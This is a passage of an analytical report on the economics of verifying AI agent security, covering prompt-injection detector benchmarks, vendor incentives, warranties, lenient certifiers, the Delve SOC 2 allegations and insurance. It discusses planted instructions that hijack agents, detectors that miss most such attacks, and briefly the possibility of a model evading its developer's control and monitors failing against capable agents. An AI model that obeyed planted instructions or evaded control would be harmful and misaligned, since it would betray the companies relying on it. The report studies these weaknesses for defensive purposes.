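The most telling result comes from a survey that the research firm Forrester conducted for Microsoft and RSA, discussed in Financial Cryptography's *Ruminations on the State of the Security Nation* (2010). Nearly every company rated its security controls as equally effective, even though the number and cost of their incidents varied widely. Some of that variation could be due to luck or to some companies attracting more attackers. But if security officers were good at judging their own products, their ratings should have varied too.

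### Tests of agent security products

Independent tests of agent tools are starting to appear, and they show how hard it is to choose a filter. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) compared 15 publicly downloadable models that detect prompt injection, some of which require accepting a license. Each detector gives a text a score and flags it if the score is above a threshold. Liu set each threshold so that the detector wrongly flagged 1% of harmless texts, then counted how many planted instructions it caught.

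Liu used three benchmarks. BIPIA contains emails, tables and code with instructions planted in them. AgentDojo simulates an agent's work in an office, a bank, a travel service and a chat system, and τ-bench simulates customer service for a retailer and an airline. To get text that was certain to be harmless, Liu replayed the correct steps for each task without a language model and recorded what the agent would have seen.

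| Detector | Caught on BIPIA | Caught on AgentDojo | Caught on τ-bench | Harmless AgentDojo tasks stopped at the default setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 95.1% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 59.8% |
| Prismor-1.5B | 4.0% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 17.5% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 10.4% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 2.1% |
| Horizon-Labs | 37.7% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 0.0% |

A detector's rank on BIPIA was almost useless for predicting its rank on AgentDojo. Liu found a Kendall's τ of 0.01 between the two rankings, where 1 means complete agreement and about 0 means no relationship. Between the two agent benchmarks, τ was 0.28. An earlier comparison, from 2025, used parts of BIPIA and found PIGuard effective. A buyer who relied on that finding could have bought a detector that catches 2% of attacks in an agent much like AgentDojo's.

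PIGuard's training data included 1,116 complete BIPIA texts, which helps to explain this. Detectors seem to work best on texts in the same form as those they learned from. But Liu found enough published training data to check only two of the 15 detectors. The developers of the other 13 know something important about their products that buyers don't, as in the lemons model.

False alarms were much more consistent, and the rankings by false alarms on AgentDojo and τ-bench agreed fairly well (0.67). One such false alarm came from PIGuard, which flagged the harmless message "Password updated." A company would notice mistakes like that within days because they stop its agents from working, but it might not notice a missed attack for months. Buyers can therefore learn which filters raise too many false alarms much more easily than they can learn which ones protect them.

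Liu's detection rates are probably optimistic. The attacks came from public benchmarks, and an attacker who knew which detector a company used could design an attack to get past it. Liu also set the thresholds using the harmless texts from the test itself, which a company couldn't do in advance. The test didn't cover filters sold only through a sales team, which may be better or worse.

Other tests have produced worse results. *ASEval* (2026) tried two general-purpose guard models on two agents. One caught 3.3% to 17.8% of harmful runs, and the other caught 2.7% to 5.6%. Some warnings came too late to prevent the harm. In *WebAgentGuard* (2026), the larger version of Meta's Prompt Guard 2 caught only 2% of attacks in one test of web-browsing agents, compared with 69% in Liu's AgentDojo test. *WebAgentGuard* introduces a competing product, so its creators had a reason to choose tests on which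 existing products do badly. But both figures could be correct, and a buyer would have to know which test better matched its own agent.

### Competing on what customers can measure

Vendors have good reason to improve whatever their customers can see. In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom modeled a worker who divides effort between several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. If spending more time on one task leaves less for the others, higher pay for measured results draws effort away from the unmeasured tasks. Teachers whose pay depends on test scores, for example, may neglect whatever the tests leave out.

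A toolmaker is in a similar position. Suppose a month of an engineer's time would bring in $60,000 of sales if spent on the dashboard, but only $10,000 if spent on detecting unusual attacks, because few customers would notice the improvement. The toolmaker will choose the dashboard, even if better detection would prevent far more harm. It will also work on speed, easy installation and reports that satisfy an auditor.

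Better measurements could make protection against catastrophes worse. If all buyers started using the same benchmark for everyday attacks, vendors would work harder on those attacks and might spend less time on rare, catastrophic ones. Whether this happens depends on how much the work that stops everyday attacks also stops the rare ones.

Some evidence fits this picture. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) reviewed 30 agents and found that business platforms define safety mainly as compliance and data security. Most of the agents came with no information about safety evaluations, and only four had safety documentation about the agent itself, not just the underlying model. A bank's security officer told Debate Security that regulators "will be satisfied if you buy the industry standard products."

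Debate Security cites an analysis of six large cybersecurity companies that together spent about 41% of their revenue on sales and marketing in 2016–17, compared with 19% at Cisco and 17% at Microsoft. Fast-growing companies often spend a lot on sales, so this doesn't prove their products were bad. But a new vendor with a better detector and a small marketing budget would have trouble getting noticed.

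### Warranties

A seller who knows a product is good can promise to pay if it fails. Suppose a good filter fails in 1% of years and a bad one in 20%, and the maker promises $1,000 per failure. The promise costs a good maker $10 a year on average and a bad one $200. If buyers will pay $150 for a filter with this warranty, the good maker in the earlier example earns $40, while a bad maker making the same offer would lose $70. Since only the good maker profits from the offer, buyers can treat the warranty as a sign of quality without understanding the filter.

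A warranty against rare catastrophes would need a very large payout. If the failure happens only once in 100,000 years even with a worthless tool, a promise of $1,000 costs the bad maker an average of one cent a year. To make copying the offer less profitable than selling the bad filter honestly for $30, the payout would have to exceed $12 million, or 80,000 times the good filter's price. At the same ratio, a tool that costs $50,000 a year would need a payout of $4 billion. Most vendors couldn't pay that, so the promise would be worth little.

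The warranties on sale are much more modest. The earliest Woods found dates from 2014, when WhiteHat Security offered a refund plus up to $250,000 of a hacked customer's costs. Thirteen more had appeared by 2023, with limits of up to $5 million. In the earlier *Cyber warranties*, Woods and Moore read the terms of 15 warranties and found that two-thirds promised only to repair or replace a defective product. None covered fines or harm to third parties, so even the generous ones gave vendors no direct reason to prevent such harm.

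Vendors can also exclude the failures that matter most. A company that reviewed source code wouldn't pay for attacks through previously unknown flaws, and a backup provider wouldn't pay for breaches caused by stolen passwords. Woods and Moore think the main benefit is that these exclusions make vendors admit what their products can't do.

Woods also compared 13,600 customer ratings of 31 products that protect laptops and servers. Products with a warranty averaged 4.81 stars out of 5, and those without one averaged 4.46. This is consistent with better vendors being more likely to offer warranties, but the ratings also reflect things like customer service, and the Forrester survey suggests that customers may not judge security very well.

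CrowdStrike announced in 2022 that it had paid no claims on its warranty in the four years since introducing it. Coalition, an insurer that sells a competing form of protection, takes this as proof that such warranties are largely marketing. But an excellent product would also have led to no claims.

### Repeat purchase

Customers can also punish a bad vendor by leaving. Akerlof lists brands among the institutions that counteract the lemons problem, because a disappointed customer will buy less from the brand in future. This should work well against a filter that keeps interrupting the finance agent or letting false invoices through, but it does nothing about a weakness that no attacker has used yet, because the customer has no reason to be disappointed.

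Grigg compares Visa with Barings, the British bank. Visa suffers millions of breaches a year, so it has plenty of evidence about what works. Barings appeared completely secure until its only breach destroyed it.

Reputations are also less useful when companies change hands. The founder of a technology assessment company told Debate Security that a product's effectiveness starts to drop once key employees can sell their shares, because the best people leave. If that is common, the recent wave of acquisitions will make the specialists' past results a poorer guide to their products. However, a large acquirer may have more money to spend on improving the products.

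### Open code, bounties and public tests

Open source code lets outsiders look for flaws before an attacker uses them, so it can help even against failures that have never happened. In October, the directory Agent Security Index recorded a security flaw in Docker's MCP gateway, whose code is public, and the version that fixed it. But code is least often public for the tools where that would be most useful. By the directory's count, 79% of MCP tools and 75% of audit tools are at least partly open source, compared with 13% of identity tools and 8% of runtime tools, which do the most to limit what agents can do.

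Public code also reveals less about a filter than about a gateway. An expert can read a gateway's rules and see what they allow, but a filter's quality depends largely on its training data. In either case, someone has to read the code, and a project with thousands of users may have very few who have done so.

Bug bounties pay people to find and report flaws. Grigg likes them because they get information from attackers, the one group that buyers and sellers can't otherwise consult. In October 2026, the security company Gray Swan started a public prompt-injection challenge with $300,000 in prizes. Contests like this reveal failures in a few weeks that a company might otherwise not see for years. They reveal less about dangers that contestants can't reproduce, such as an agent far more capable than any available today.

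Public tests have an advantage over warranties and repeat purchase because nobody has to wait for a real disaster to learn whether a product works. An electricity company could build a simulated grid and see whether a hijacked agent can get past the limit of one substation at a time. The test wouldn't prove that the limit will always hold, but it would expose a worthless one. Liu recommends testing filters on the agent's own data, allowing few false alarms, and checking the data used to train the detector.

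A badly designed test can mislead buyers, as BIPIA did with PIGuard. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) describes similar trouble in older fields, including one kind of intrusion detection where the reported results depended on how researchers built the test data and how common they made the attacks. Vendors may also fight results they dislike. Debate Security mentions a 2017 dispute between CrowdStrike and the testing company NSS Labs.

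Somebody also has to pay for good tests. In an example from Debate Security, attackers spend $500,000 looking for a flaw in a popular product, while each customer spends $10,000 on testing it. Fifty customers could match the attackers by pooling their budgets, but each would rather let the other 49 pay. Debate Security found that many customers are happy to rely on free advice from their peers. The vendor has more to gain from a test than any single customer does, as long as the product passes.

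## Certificates paid for by the companies they certify

The vendor usually pays for the test because it has the most to gain from a good result. It hires a certifier, such as a laboratory or an accounting firm, and the honest-checkers premise is that buyers can rely on the result. Certifiers deserve that trust mainly when other people can cheaply repeat their work. A certifier risks very little by passing every vendor if only a catastrophe would prove it wrong.

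### What a certifier adds

A certifier saves buyers from all running the same test. In the earlier example, a good filter costs its maker $100 per customer and is worth $150 to a buyer. Suppose a proper test costs $100,000 and the good filter has 10,000 customers. If every customer ran the test, they would spend $1 billion in total. A certifier runs it once, and the maker pays $10 per customer. The maker can then charge up to $150 and earn up to $40 per customer, so it has no reason to leave the market.

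The certificate is worth even more to a bad maker. A bad filter with a certificate would also sell for up to $150, so its maker would earn as much as $130 per customer instead of at most $10. With 10,000 customers, a false pass is worth up to $1.2 million, or 12 times the cost of the test. Few makers would offer a bribe, but many might look for a less thorough certifier.

### Whether competition makes certifiers more honest

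Economic theory gives two opposite answers. *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (Lizzeri, 1999) shows that a certifier with no competitors may reveal almost nothing, even if its tests are perfect and it never lies.

Suppose that filters cost nothing to make and that their value to buyers is spread evenly from $0 to $100. The only certifier charges $49 per filter and gives the same certificate to everyone who pays. Buyers assume that a filter without a certificate is worthless. If every maker pays, a certified filter is worth $50 on average, so it sells for $50 and its maker keeps $1. A maker who doesn't pay earns nothing, so every maker pays, and buyers learn nothing from the certificate.

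The certifier would lose money by revealing more. If it published what each filter was worth, only makers whose filters were worth more than the fee would pay. Its best fee would then be $50, half of the makers would pay it, and the certifier would earn an average of $25 per filter instead of $49. (If some filters did more harm than good, it would refuse those, so a pass would mean only that the product was better than nothing.)

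A competing certifier can draw makers away by charging $10 to publish each filter's true worth. The maker of a $90 filter would then keep $80 instead of $1. As the makers of the best filters switch, the old certificate loses value, so more makers switch too. Lizzeri shows that competition can lead to full disclosure in this way.

Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro (2012) reach nearly the opposite conclusion in *The Credit Ratings Game*, a model of bond-rating agencies. A bond's seller hears the rating before paying for it and can go elsewhere if it is bad. Some investors take a published rating at face value. A second agency can then make the market less efficient, because the seller gets another chance at a good rating. Agencies may also inflate ratings to win business, and are more likely to do so in a boom, when bonds rarely fail and more investors are trusting.

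Shopping for ratings does damage even if every certifier is honest. Suppose each laboratory passes a bad filter by mistake 20% of the time. If a vendor tries five laboratories and their mistakes are independent, it has a 67% chance of getting at least one pass, which it can advertise while hiding any failures.

The two models differ in these assumptions:

| | Lizzeri | Bolton and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
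| Can the certifier secretly break its own rules? | No | Yes |
| When does the client pay? | Before the test | After hearing the result |
| Do buyers understand what a certificate means? | All of them | Some take it at face value |
| How accurate are the tests? | Perfect | Sometimes wrong |

Each model has some support from real markets. Jin, Kato and List (2010) studied companies that grade the condition of sports cards in *That's News to Me!* Later entrants used finer grades and more precise cutoffs than the first grader, as Lizzeri's model would suggest. In *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, Becker and Milbourn (2011) found that when Fitch became a serious rival to Moody's and S&P, the two older agencies' ratings rose and became worse at predicting default.

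The market for agent tools looks more like the bond market. A vendor generally doesn't have to publish the tests it failed, and many buyers want a document that will satisfy an auditor. A card collector, by contrast, can look at the card and will personally lose money if the grade is wrong. Bolton and colleagues suggest that clients pay before they hear the result and that every rating be published. A large bank could get some of this disclosure by asking its suppliers for every report they had commissioned, though it would have to trust them to include the unfavorable ones.

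### When leniency pays

A certifier that cares only about money will pass weak clients when

F > p × R

where F is what the leniency earns, p is the chance that somebody exposes it, and R is the value of the reputation the certifier would then lose.

Suppose a certifier has 50 weak clients, each of which pays $20,000 a year and would leave if denied a certificate. Passing them all earns the certifier $1 million a year. If it has a 2% chance each year of being exposed and losing its $30 million business, leniency costs it an average of $600,000 a year, leaving it $400,000 ahead. It would become strict if the chance of exposure rose above 3.3%, or if its business were worth more than $50 million.

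Competition can affect both sides of this condition. It raises F, because clients who fail can go to another certifier. It also lowers R if it reduces the certifier's future profits, because a business that barely makes money isn't worth much to protect.

If the 50 clients' safeguards against catastrophe are worthless, and each client has the 1 in 100,000 yearly chance of a catastrophe used earlier, the chance that a catastrophe exposes the certifier in any one year is about 0.05%. Leniency then costs the certifier an average of $15,000 a year and still earns it $1 million in fees. Its business would have to be worth more than $2 billion for the average loss to exceed those fees.

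The certifier might also get caught before any catastrophe, if an employee talks or somebody repeats the tests. Many examiners have professional pride, or a license they could lose, so they may be much stricter than the formula implies. But pride doesn't help a certifier stay in business if clients keep leaving for a more lenient one.

The problem may be worse for evaluators of frontier models, because they have so few potential customers. An evaluator that earned $2 million a year from each of five developers would lose a fifth of its income if one left after failing an evaluation. If the evaluator's business were worth $30 million, leniency would pay unless the chance of exposure exceeded 6.7%. METR takes no payment for work such as its Hugging Face investigation, but it still needs developers to give it access, and they could choose another evaluator next time.

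### Privacy seals and vehicle inspections

TRUSTe sold seals that websites displayed to show they respected visitors' privacy. In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications and Search Results*, Edelman (2011) checked whether sites with the seal deserved more trust. He compared a list of about half a million popular sites with safety ratings from SiteAdvisor, which tested sites for problems such as spam and unwanted software. SiteAdvisor rated 5.4% of TRUSTe's certified sites untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the other sites.

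Edelman explains this by arguing that the TRUSTe seal was easy to get and most valuable to sites that visitors had reason to distrust. A stricter seal from BBBOnline, part of the Better Business Bureau, seemed to have some value. These findings don't show that the TRUSTe seal made any site worse. SiteAdvisor measured different things from those TRUSTe certified, and Edelman advised SiteAdvisor. But a buyer who treated the TRUSTe seal as a sign of general safety would have done better to ignore it.

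In 2014 the US Federal Trade Commission alleged that TRUSTe had also failed to carry out annual reviews of certified sites more than 1,000 times between 2006 and 2013. TRUSTe settled for $200,000, or less than $200 per missed review, which is a small penalty for seven years of saved work unless it also lost customers.

Vehicle inspections are better evidence on competition because there are so many of them. New York State licenses private garages to test vehicle emissions and limits what they can charge. Drivers choose the garage, and a driver whose car fails has to pay for repairs. Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, analyzed 28 million tests at more than 11,000 garages. Garages with more competitors nearby passed considerably more vehicles and were more likely to lose customers whose cars they failed.

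The researchers couldn't watch the tests, so they inferred leniency from pass rates after allowing for differences between vehicles. The price limit also matters, because garages that can't compete by charging less have more reason to compete by failing fewer cars. Certifiers of agent tools can set their own prices, which might reduce the pressure to be lenient, but a certifier that charges very little also has to save time on some part of its work.

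### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence comes from an experiment with 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat, which required the plants to hire outside auditors to measure their pollution and report it to the regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) changed this arrangement for about half of the plants, chosen at random, over two years, and describe the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

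- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central fund, not from the plant.
- Engineers repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements soon afterwards.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their measurements were accurate.

Under the old arrangement, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, a kind of air pollution, when 59% actually did. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit. Auditors under the new arrangement were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard. The plants then cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, presumably because they expected the regulator to act on accurate reports.

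The auditors' skill or character doesn't explain this, because some auditors worked under both arrangements at once and reported more honestly when the plant wasn't their customer.

The experiment changed both sides of the leniency condition. Under random assignment, auditors could not win business from the plant by being lenient, which brought F close to zero. The repeat measurements raised p. Because the researchers introduced most of the changes together, it is hard to tell how much each contributed.

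Repeat checks could make leniency unprofitable for the certifier with 50 weak clients. If somebody rechecked one client in 20 at random each year, there would be a 92% chance of rechecking at least one of the 50. If a single discovery ruined the certifier, the expected cost of leniency would be nearly $28 million. Even if only one discovery in ten did so, the expected cost would be nearly $2.8 million, well above the $1 million in fees.

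A second certifier can catch the first one's mistakes only if someone can tell what the right answer was. An engineer can take a reading from a chimney with a probe, and could recheck a limit on an agent just as easily. But nobody has a comparable way to measure whether a monitor can catch a much more capable agent, so a second certifier would repeat the same inadequate test and get the same clean result.

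### Security laboratories

Common Criteria is an international standard for testing the security of technology products. The vendor describes what its product should protect against, then chooses and pays a licensed laboratory to test it. A national authority supervises the laboratory and issues the certificate. About 30 countries recognize each other's certificates, at least for the lower levels of testing, so vendors can often choose the country as well as the laboratory.

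Anderson's 2001 paper on the economics of security compared Common Criteria with an earlier American system in which the government tested products. Government testers were slow and expensive but had no reason to please the vendor. Under Common Criteria, a vendor has an incentive to look for the laboratory that will test its product least strictly.

Researchers found serious flaws in products that had been through paid evaluations. In *Thinking Inside the Box*, Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson (2008) showed that they could record card details and PINs from two payment terminals widely used in Britain by inserting a paper clip or a needle into the right spot. Banks' representatives had called such terminals "Common Criteria Evaluated", but the official British scheme hadn't certified them, a difference customers could easily have missed.

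An accurate certificate can also be of little use to buyers. Windows 2000 received a security certificate in 2002. In *Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation* (2003), the computer scientist Jonathan Shapiro pointed out that its requirements were written for settings where users weren't hostile and attempts to break in were only casual or accidental. The laboratory could test the product perfectly against those requirements without learning how well it would withstand a determined attacker on the internet.

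These are individual cases, and nobody seems to have compared the pass rates of strict and lenient laboratories as Bennett and colleagues did for garages. The terminals show only that evaluators missed something, which an honest laboratory could also do. So Common Criteria is good evidence that vendors influence what a certificate covers, but weaker evidence that their choice of laboratory corrupts the result.

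### The SOC 2 report

Businesses often ask for a SOC 2 report before buying software. To produce one, an independent accountant examines the seller's controls, which are measures such as access limits, backups and staff training, using criteria written by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility* explains that the report can cover security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. A Type I report assesses how the seller designed its controls. A Type II report also assesses whether they worked over a period, often between three months and a year.

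The AICPA says that a SOC 2 report is not a certification, and Journal of Accountancy's *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know* makes the same point to accountants. The report gives an accountant's opinion and describes the tests and their results, and readers are supposed to judge for themselves. In practice, some buyers only check that a report exists.

A SOC 2 report on a toolmaker mostly shows how well the toolmaker looks after its customers' data. It doesn't normally measure how many planted instructions the toolmaker's filter catches, so a toolmaker could get a flawless report even if its filter misses 98% of attacks.

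A SOC 2 report is more useful for companies that run agents. Controls on who can access what are a central part of SOC 2, so an accountant who honestly checked the limits on an agent's credentials would help prevent a blackout, even if the report didn't mention blackouts.

But the accountant works for the company under examination. Probo, a compliance vendor, complains in *An open letter to AICPA and ISO accreditation bodies* (2026) that a company whose auditor is too strict "picks someone else next time", and that auditors know this. Software vendors have added to the pressure. Dozens of them now sell tools that collect evidence for the audit. Journal of Accountancy reports that some promise results within weeks or even hours and refer their customers to accounting firms. An auditor who depends on those referrals could lose many clients at once by being strict.

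Sean Linton, who chairs the AICPA's working group on SOC 2, told the journal that mid-sized accounting firms face "intense fee pressures". Terry O'Brien, another member, described high-volume firms whose reports are identical except for the client's logo. Both work for firms that compete with the cheap providers, so they have a commercial reason to complain. Still, the journal published this in February 2026, a month before a whistleblower made much more specific allegations.

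### The allegations against Delve

Delve is a startup that sells compliance software and says it uses AI agents to speed up the work. In January 2026, one of its founders claimed it had more than 1,000 customers, according to Inc.'s *The Delve scandal*. In March, an anonymous whistleblower who works for one of those customers accused the company of selling fake compliance (deepdelver, 2026, *Delve*).

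The accusation rests largely on a leak. In December 2025, hundreds of Delve's customers were told by email that a spreadsheet with links to their audit reports had been open to the public. Deepdelver collected 494 SOC 2 reports from it and searched them for identical text. The same odd sentence about an "Endpoint Security Solution" appeared in 493 reports, and another sentence, with a grammatical mistake, in 492.

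Customers of the same software may adopt the same policies, so identical descriptions do not prove fraud. The auditors' conclusions are harder to explain. The set included 259 Type II reports, and by deepdelver's count, the auditor stated in every one that the same four controls could not be tested because the relevant event had never happened. According to the reports, no company had a security incident, changed key staff significantly or lost a customer during the period.

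Some small startups might well go three months without losing a customer. But if each of the 259 companies had an independent 99% chance of doing so, the chance that all of them did would be about 7%. If each had a 90% chance, it would be about one in 700 billion. So it is much more likely that somebody copied the conclusion than that 259 auditors reached it separately.

Deepdelver also alleges that some drafts contained the auditor's conclusions before the customer had described its own systems, and that Delve's software supplied minutes of board meetings that never took place. If so, the auditors were signing off on conclusions about companies they hadn't examined.

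Prices were low. Deepdelver's company negotiated Delve's offer for SOC 2 down from $15,000 to $6,000, with a second standard and a penetration test included. An auditor contacted later reportedly offered to do both audits for less than $2,000, although the whistleblower didn't publish that conversation. At $100 an hour, that fee would pay for less than 20 hours of work in total.

Delve denied the original accusations. Its chief executive, Karun Kaushik, wrote to customers that the December email contained "falsified claims" and that their audit reports remained valid. He said human error had exposed a document with links to draft reports, and that no outsider had accessed Delve's platform or databases. In an article about its process, the company said no two audit reports were the same.

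A draft template with a provisional conclusion would be much less serious if an auditor tested the controls before signing. Deepdelver compared several drafts with the final reports and found that the text differed only in the signature. This is evidence against Delve's account, but it comes from an anonymous accuser. An investigator with access to the auditors' files could settle the matter far better.

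If the allegations are true, the problem became widely known because somebody forgot to make a spreadsheet private, not because buyers read the reports. Deepdelver says that quite a few large companies never looked at the report from the whistleblower's employer, which is how the trusting investors behave in Bolton and colleagues' model. Others asked hard questions, and the employer lost several deals because it couldn't answer them, so careful buyers can protect themselves.

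### What has happened since

The startup program Y Combinator asked Delve, which it had backed, to leave around April 3, according to *The Delve Scandal* (2026), a blog post by the compliance vendor Captain Compliance. The post quotes a leaked message in which Y Combinator's chief executive says that trust had broken down. An investor's loss of trust isn't a finding of fraud, and the post also covers a separate accusation that Delve resold another startup's open-source software as its own.

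No court or regulator appears to have published a ruling on whether the reports were false. Delve's customers may face some of the consequences, whatever happens to Delve. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that companies that relied on flawed certifications may be liable for them. Corporate Compliance Insights' *SOC 2 broken Delve scandal shows* says at least one public company reportedly mentioned its SOC 2 status in filings to the US securities regulator. This risk gives customers a reason to choose a real auditor, but only if they realize they might not have one.

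The AICPA has responded to the broader problem of copied reports with new guidance for peer reviewers. American accounting firms that do this work undergo peer review, in which another firm examines a sample of it, typically every three years. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* describes the guidance, which dates from May 2026 and explains how to spot copying. One report is often not enough to reveal it, so a reviewer who sees warning signs may compare about five. If the risk assessments and tests are identical and ignore differences between clients, the reviewer will probably conclude that the work fell short of professional standards. The AICPA also planned, starting in June, to contact reviewers of firms that do SOC 2 work early in the review process.

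This would be effective against the pattern in the leaked reports, because any five of the 494 would include at least four with the same sentence about endpoint security. It would also change the condition for leniency, because exposure would no longer depend on a leak or a breach.

Peer review would do less about an auditor who writes a different report for each client but is too lenient with all of them. The accounting firm also normally chooses and pays its own peer reviewer, which recreates the original conflict of interest one level up. The AICPA partly addresses this by having an expert check the reviewer's work in some cases.

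Another response concerns contracts between auditors and software vendors. Journal of Accountancy's *SOC Engagements* advises accountants to look closely at terms that give the vendor control over their judgment, their evidence or too much of their income. Dependence on the vendor for income is the hardest of these problems to fix, because an auditor can keep complete control of the evidence and still rely on the vendor for clients.

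### The draft criteria on AI

In October 2026 the AICPA proposed new SOC 2 criteria, with comments due by January 15, 2027, as CPA Practice Advisor's *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria* (2026) reports. If approved, they will apply to examinations that start on or after December 31, 2027, though companies may adopt them earlier. Umesh (2026), in *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*, lists the new material on AI:

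- governance of AI and monitoring of models
- manipulation of prompts and poisoning of data
- management of training data
- disclosure of AI-generated output
- risks from automated decisions

These appear as points of focus, which guide companies and auditors on what to consider under each criterion. Under the existing criteria, an auditor doesn't have to check every point of focus separately. Unless the new version changes this, a company could receive a clean report without the auditor specifically testing whether a line in an invoice can hijack its finance agent.

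The material on prompt manipulation is still the most promising for preventing catastrophes, since it concerns agent hijacking. An auditor can test whether a planted instruction redirects an agent, and someone else could check the auditor's result.

Other routes to a catastrophe get little attention. None of the topics Umesh lists covers whether a model could help someone design a pathogen or whether it would evade its developer's control. KPMG's *SOC reporting AI risks trust services criteria* highlights AI risks similar to those in the AICPA's list, including data quality, reliability, bias, security and privacy. The AICPA's separate certification for AI agents, a joint project with the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, covers "business risk", according to Bramwell's *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (2026).

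This is partly because SOC 2 auditors judge a company's controls largely against the commitments it has made to its customers, and few customers would think to ask for a promise about pathogens. A developer could make such a promise, but the accountant checking it would need the skills and access of a capability evaluator.

An examination can also miss risks that fall outside its boundaries. In November the AICPA published a second draft, this one on how companies should describe the system that the auditor examines (CPA Practice Advisor, *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria*, 2026). A developer's report might cover the service it sells to banks and leave out the unreleased models that its researchers use. And because each report covers one company's system, 1,000 companies could all receive honest, clean reports while depending on the same faulty gateway.

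## Insurers as checkers who pay when they are wrong

An insurer has to pay claims when it misjudges a customer, while a certifier that misjudges a client loses its reputation only if somebody exposes the mistake. Insurers are therefore the most promising candidates for the honest checkers in the optimistic argument, and they did the job well with some older technologies. But they pay only for the losses a policy covers, up to its limit, and have little reason to check for anything beyond that.

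### What an accurate check is worth

The hypothetical company with $2 billion in assets has a 2% chance each year of an ordinary incident that costs $20 million. An insurer that covers the whole loss would pay an average of $400,000 a year, or $200,000 if the company has a safeguard that halves the chance. If the insurer gives a discount for a safeguard that doesn't work, it loses $200,000 a year on average. The lenient certifier in the earlier example earned $20,000 a year from each weak client. If it had also insured those clients on these terms, it would have lost an average of ten times that amount on each.

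An insurer can refuse a risky customer, charge it more, or require a safeguard before covering it. It needs to do some of this because insurance weakens the customer's motive to be careful. A company with full cover loses little when its finance agent pays the wrong account, so it may stop paying for the tools that prevent such mistakes.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) makes the case for insurers at length. By some estimates, more than 500 firms in the UK alone sell assurance for AI. These firms stand to lose little if an assessment is wrong, but an insurer that relies on a bad audit could lose a lot, so it would look for accurate auditors.

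Cristian Trout, the lead author, works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup that certifies agents and sells insurance for them. Three of the other 36 authors also work there, and many of the rest work for insurers or brokers. These ties are a reason to be somewhat skeptical of their enthusiasm for insurance and to give extra weight to the limits they admit it has.

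### Electrical fires and anesthetics

In 1894 American property insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories (UL) to deal with fires caused by electrical equipment, which was then new. UL wrote safety standards, tested products against them and certified those that passed. Insurers and retailers came to expect its mark. Electrical codes later required some products to be certified by UL or another approved laboratory.

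UL continued this work long after electricity stopped being new. In 1995 it investigated a device that cuts the power when it detects a dangerous electrical arc, and it published a standard the following year. The US electrical code adopted a requirement for the device in 1999. Trout and colleagues report that home fires involving electrical failure fell 27%, from over 63,000 in 1996 to about 46,000 in 2019, though one device can't account for the whole drop. Insurers no longer fund UL.

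Insurers had two advantages here. Fires were common, so insurers soon learned from claims which products were dangerous. They also covered many buildings on the same street, so they gained when one owner's safer wiring protected the neighbors, a benefit no single owner would have paid for.

The second advantage could matter for catastrophes. In the earlier example of a $1 trillion loss spread evenly over a million companies, halving the risk was worth $5 a year to each victim. An insurer that covered 100,000 of the victims in full would gain $500,000 a year, which is enough to pay for some research or lobbying. (It would have to be able to pay $100 billion, however. If it had only $20 billion to lose, the gain would be $100,000.)

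Medicine is another good precedent. In response to rising malpractice premiums, insurers opened their claims files to the American Society of Anesthesiologists, which studied what had gone wrong and recommended safer practices. Doctors who adopted them paid 15% to 25% less for insurance. Anesthesia deaths fell from about 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s. Equipment also improved in that period, so it is hard to say how much of the decline came from the insurers.

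Agents change much faster than wiring or anesthetics. The arc detector took about four years to get from UL's investigation to the electrical code. Trout and colleagues say the length of task an agent can complete alone is doubling roughly every four months. At that pace, task length would grow about 4,000-fold in four years, and a standard that took as long as UL's would describe agents nobody used anymore.

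### Why cyber insurers did less

Cyber insurance is a closer but less encouraging comparison. In 2020 Woods and Moore, who studied the warranties described earlier, looked at how cyber insurers assess customers, prescribe security measures and help after an attack. They identified market forces that limit how much good this does. In 2022 the law professors Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz argued more generally that insurers often lack the information and the incentive to regulate their customers well.

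Competition is one reason insurers may not inspect customers thoroughly. A thorough inspection costs money and annoys the customer, who can go to an insurer with a shorter questionnaire. The problem is worst when premiums are low and insurers are competing hard for business. Trout and colleagues think that insurers could have spread multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password) much earlier if they had agreed on minimum requirements. Instead, the surge in ransomware caught them unprepared, and premiums rose abruptly in 2020 and 2021. An insurer that demands more than its rivals can lose customers, much as the strict garages in New York lost those whose cars they failed.

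Insurers also kept their claims data to themselves. A company's history of attacks helps its insurer set a better price than rivals can, so sharing that history gives away an advantage, even though all insurers would learn more from pooled data. Several large insurers did set up a shared database in 2021.

Insurers also don't keep all the risk they take on. Cyber insurers pass about half of their premiums to reinsurers, companies that insure insurers. If an insurer also passes on half of every claim, mistaking a weak customer for a strong one costs it $100,000 a year in the example above, instead of $200,000. The reinsurer pays the rest, but it usually hasn't inspected the customer.

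An insurer can also reduce its claims without making anyone safer, by narrowing the policy or hiring lawyers who are good at limiting what the customer has to pay. Trout and colleagues concede that insurers have sometimes done the opposite of what the anesthesiologists did, helping customers hide damaging findings after an incident because a candid report could be used in a lawsuit.

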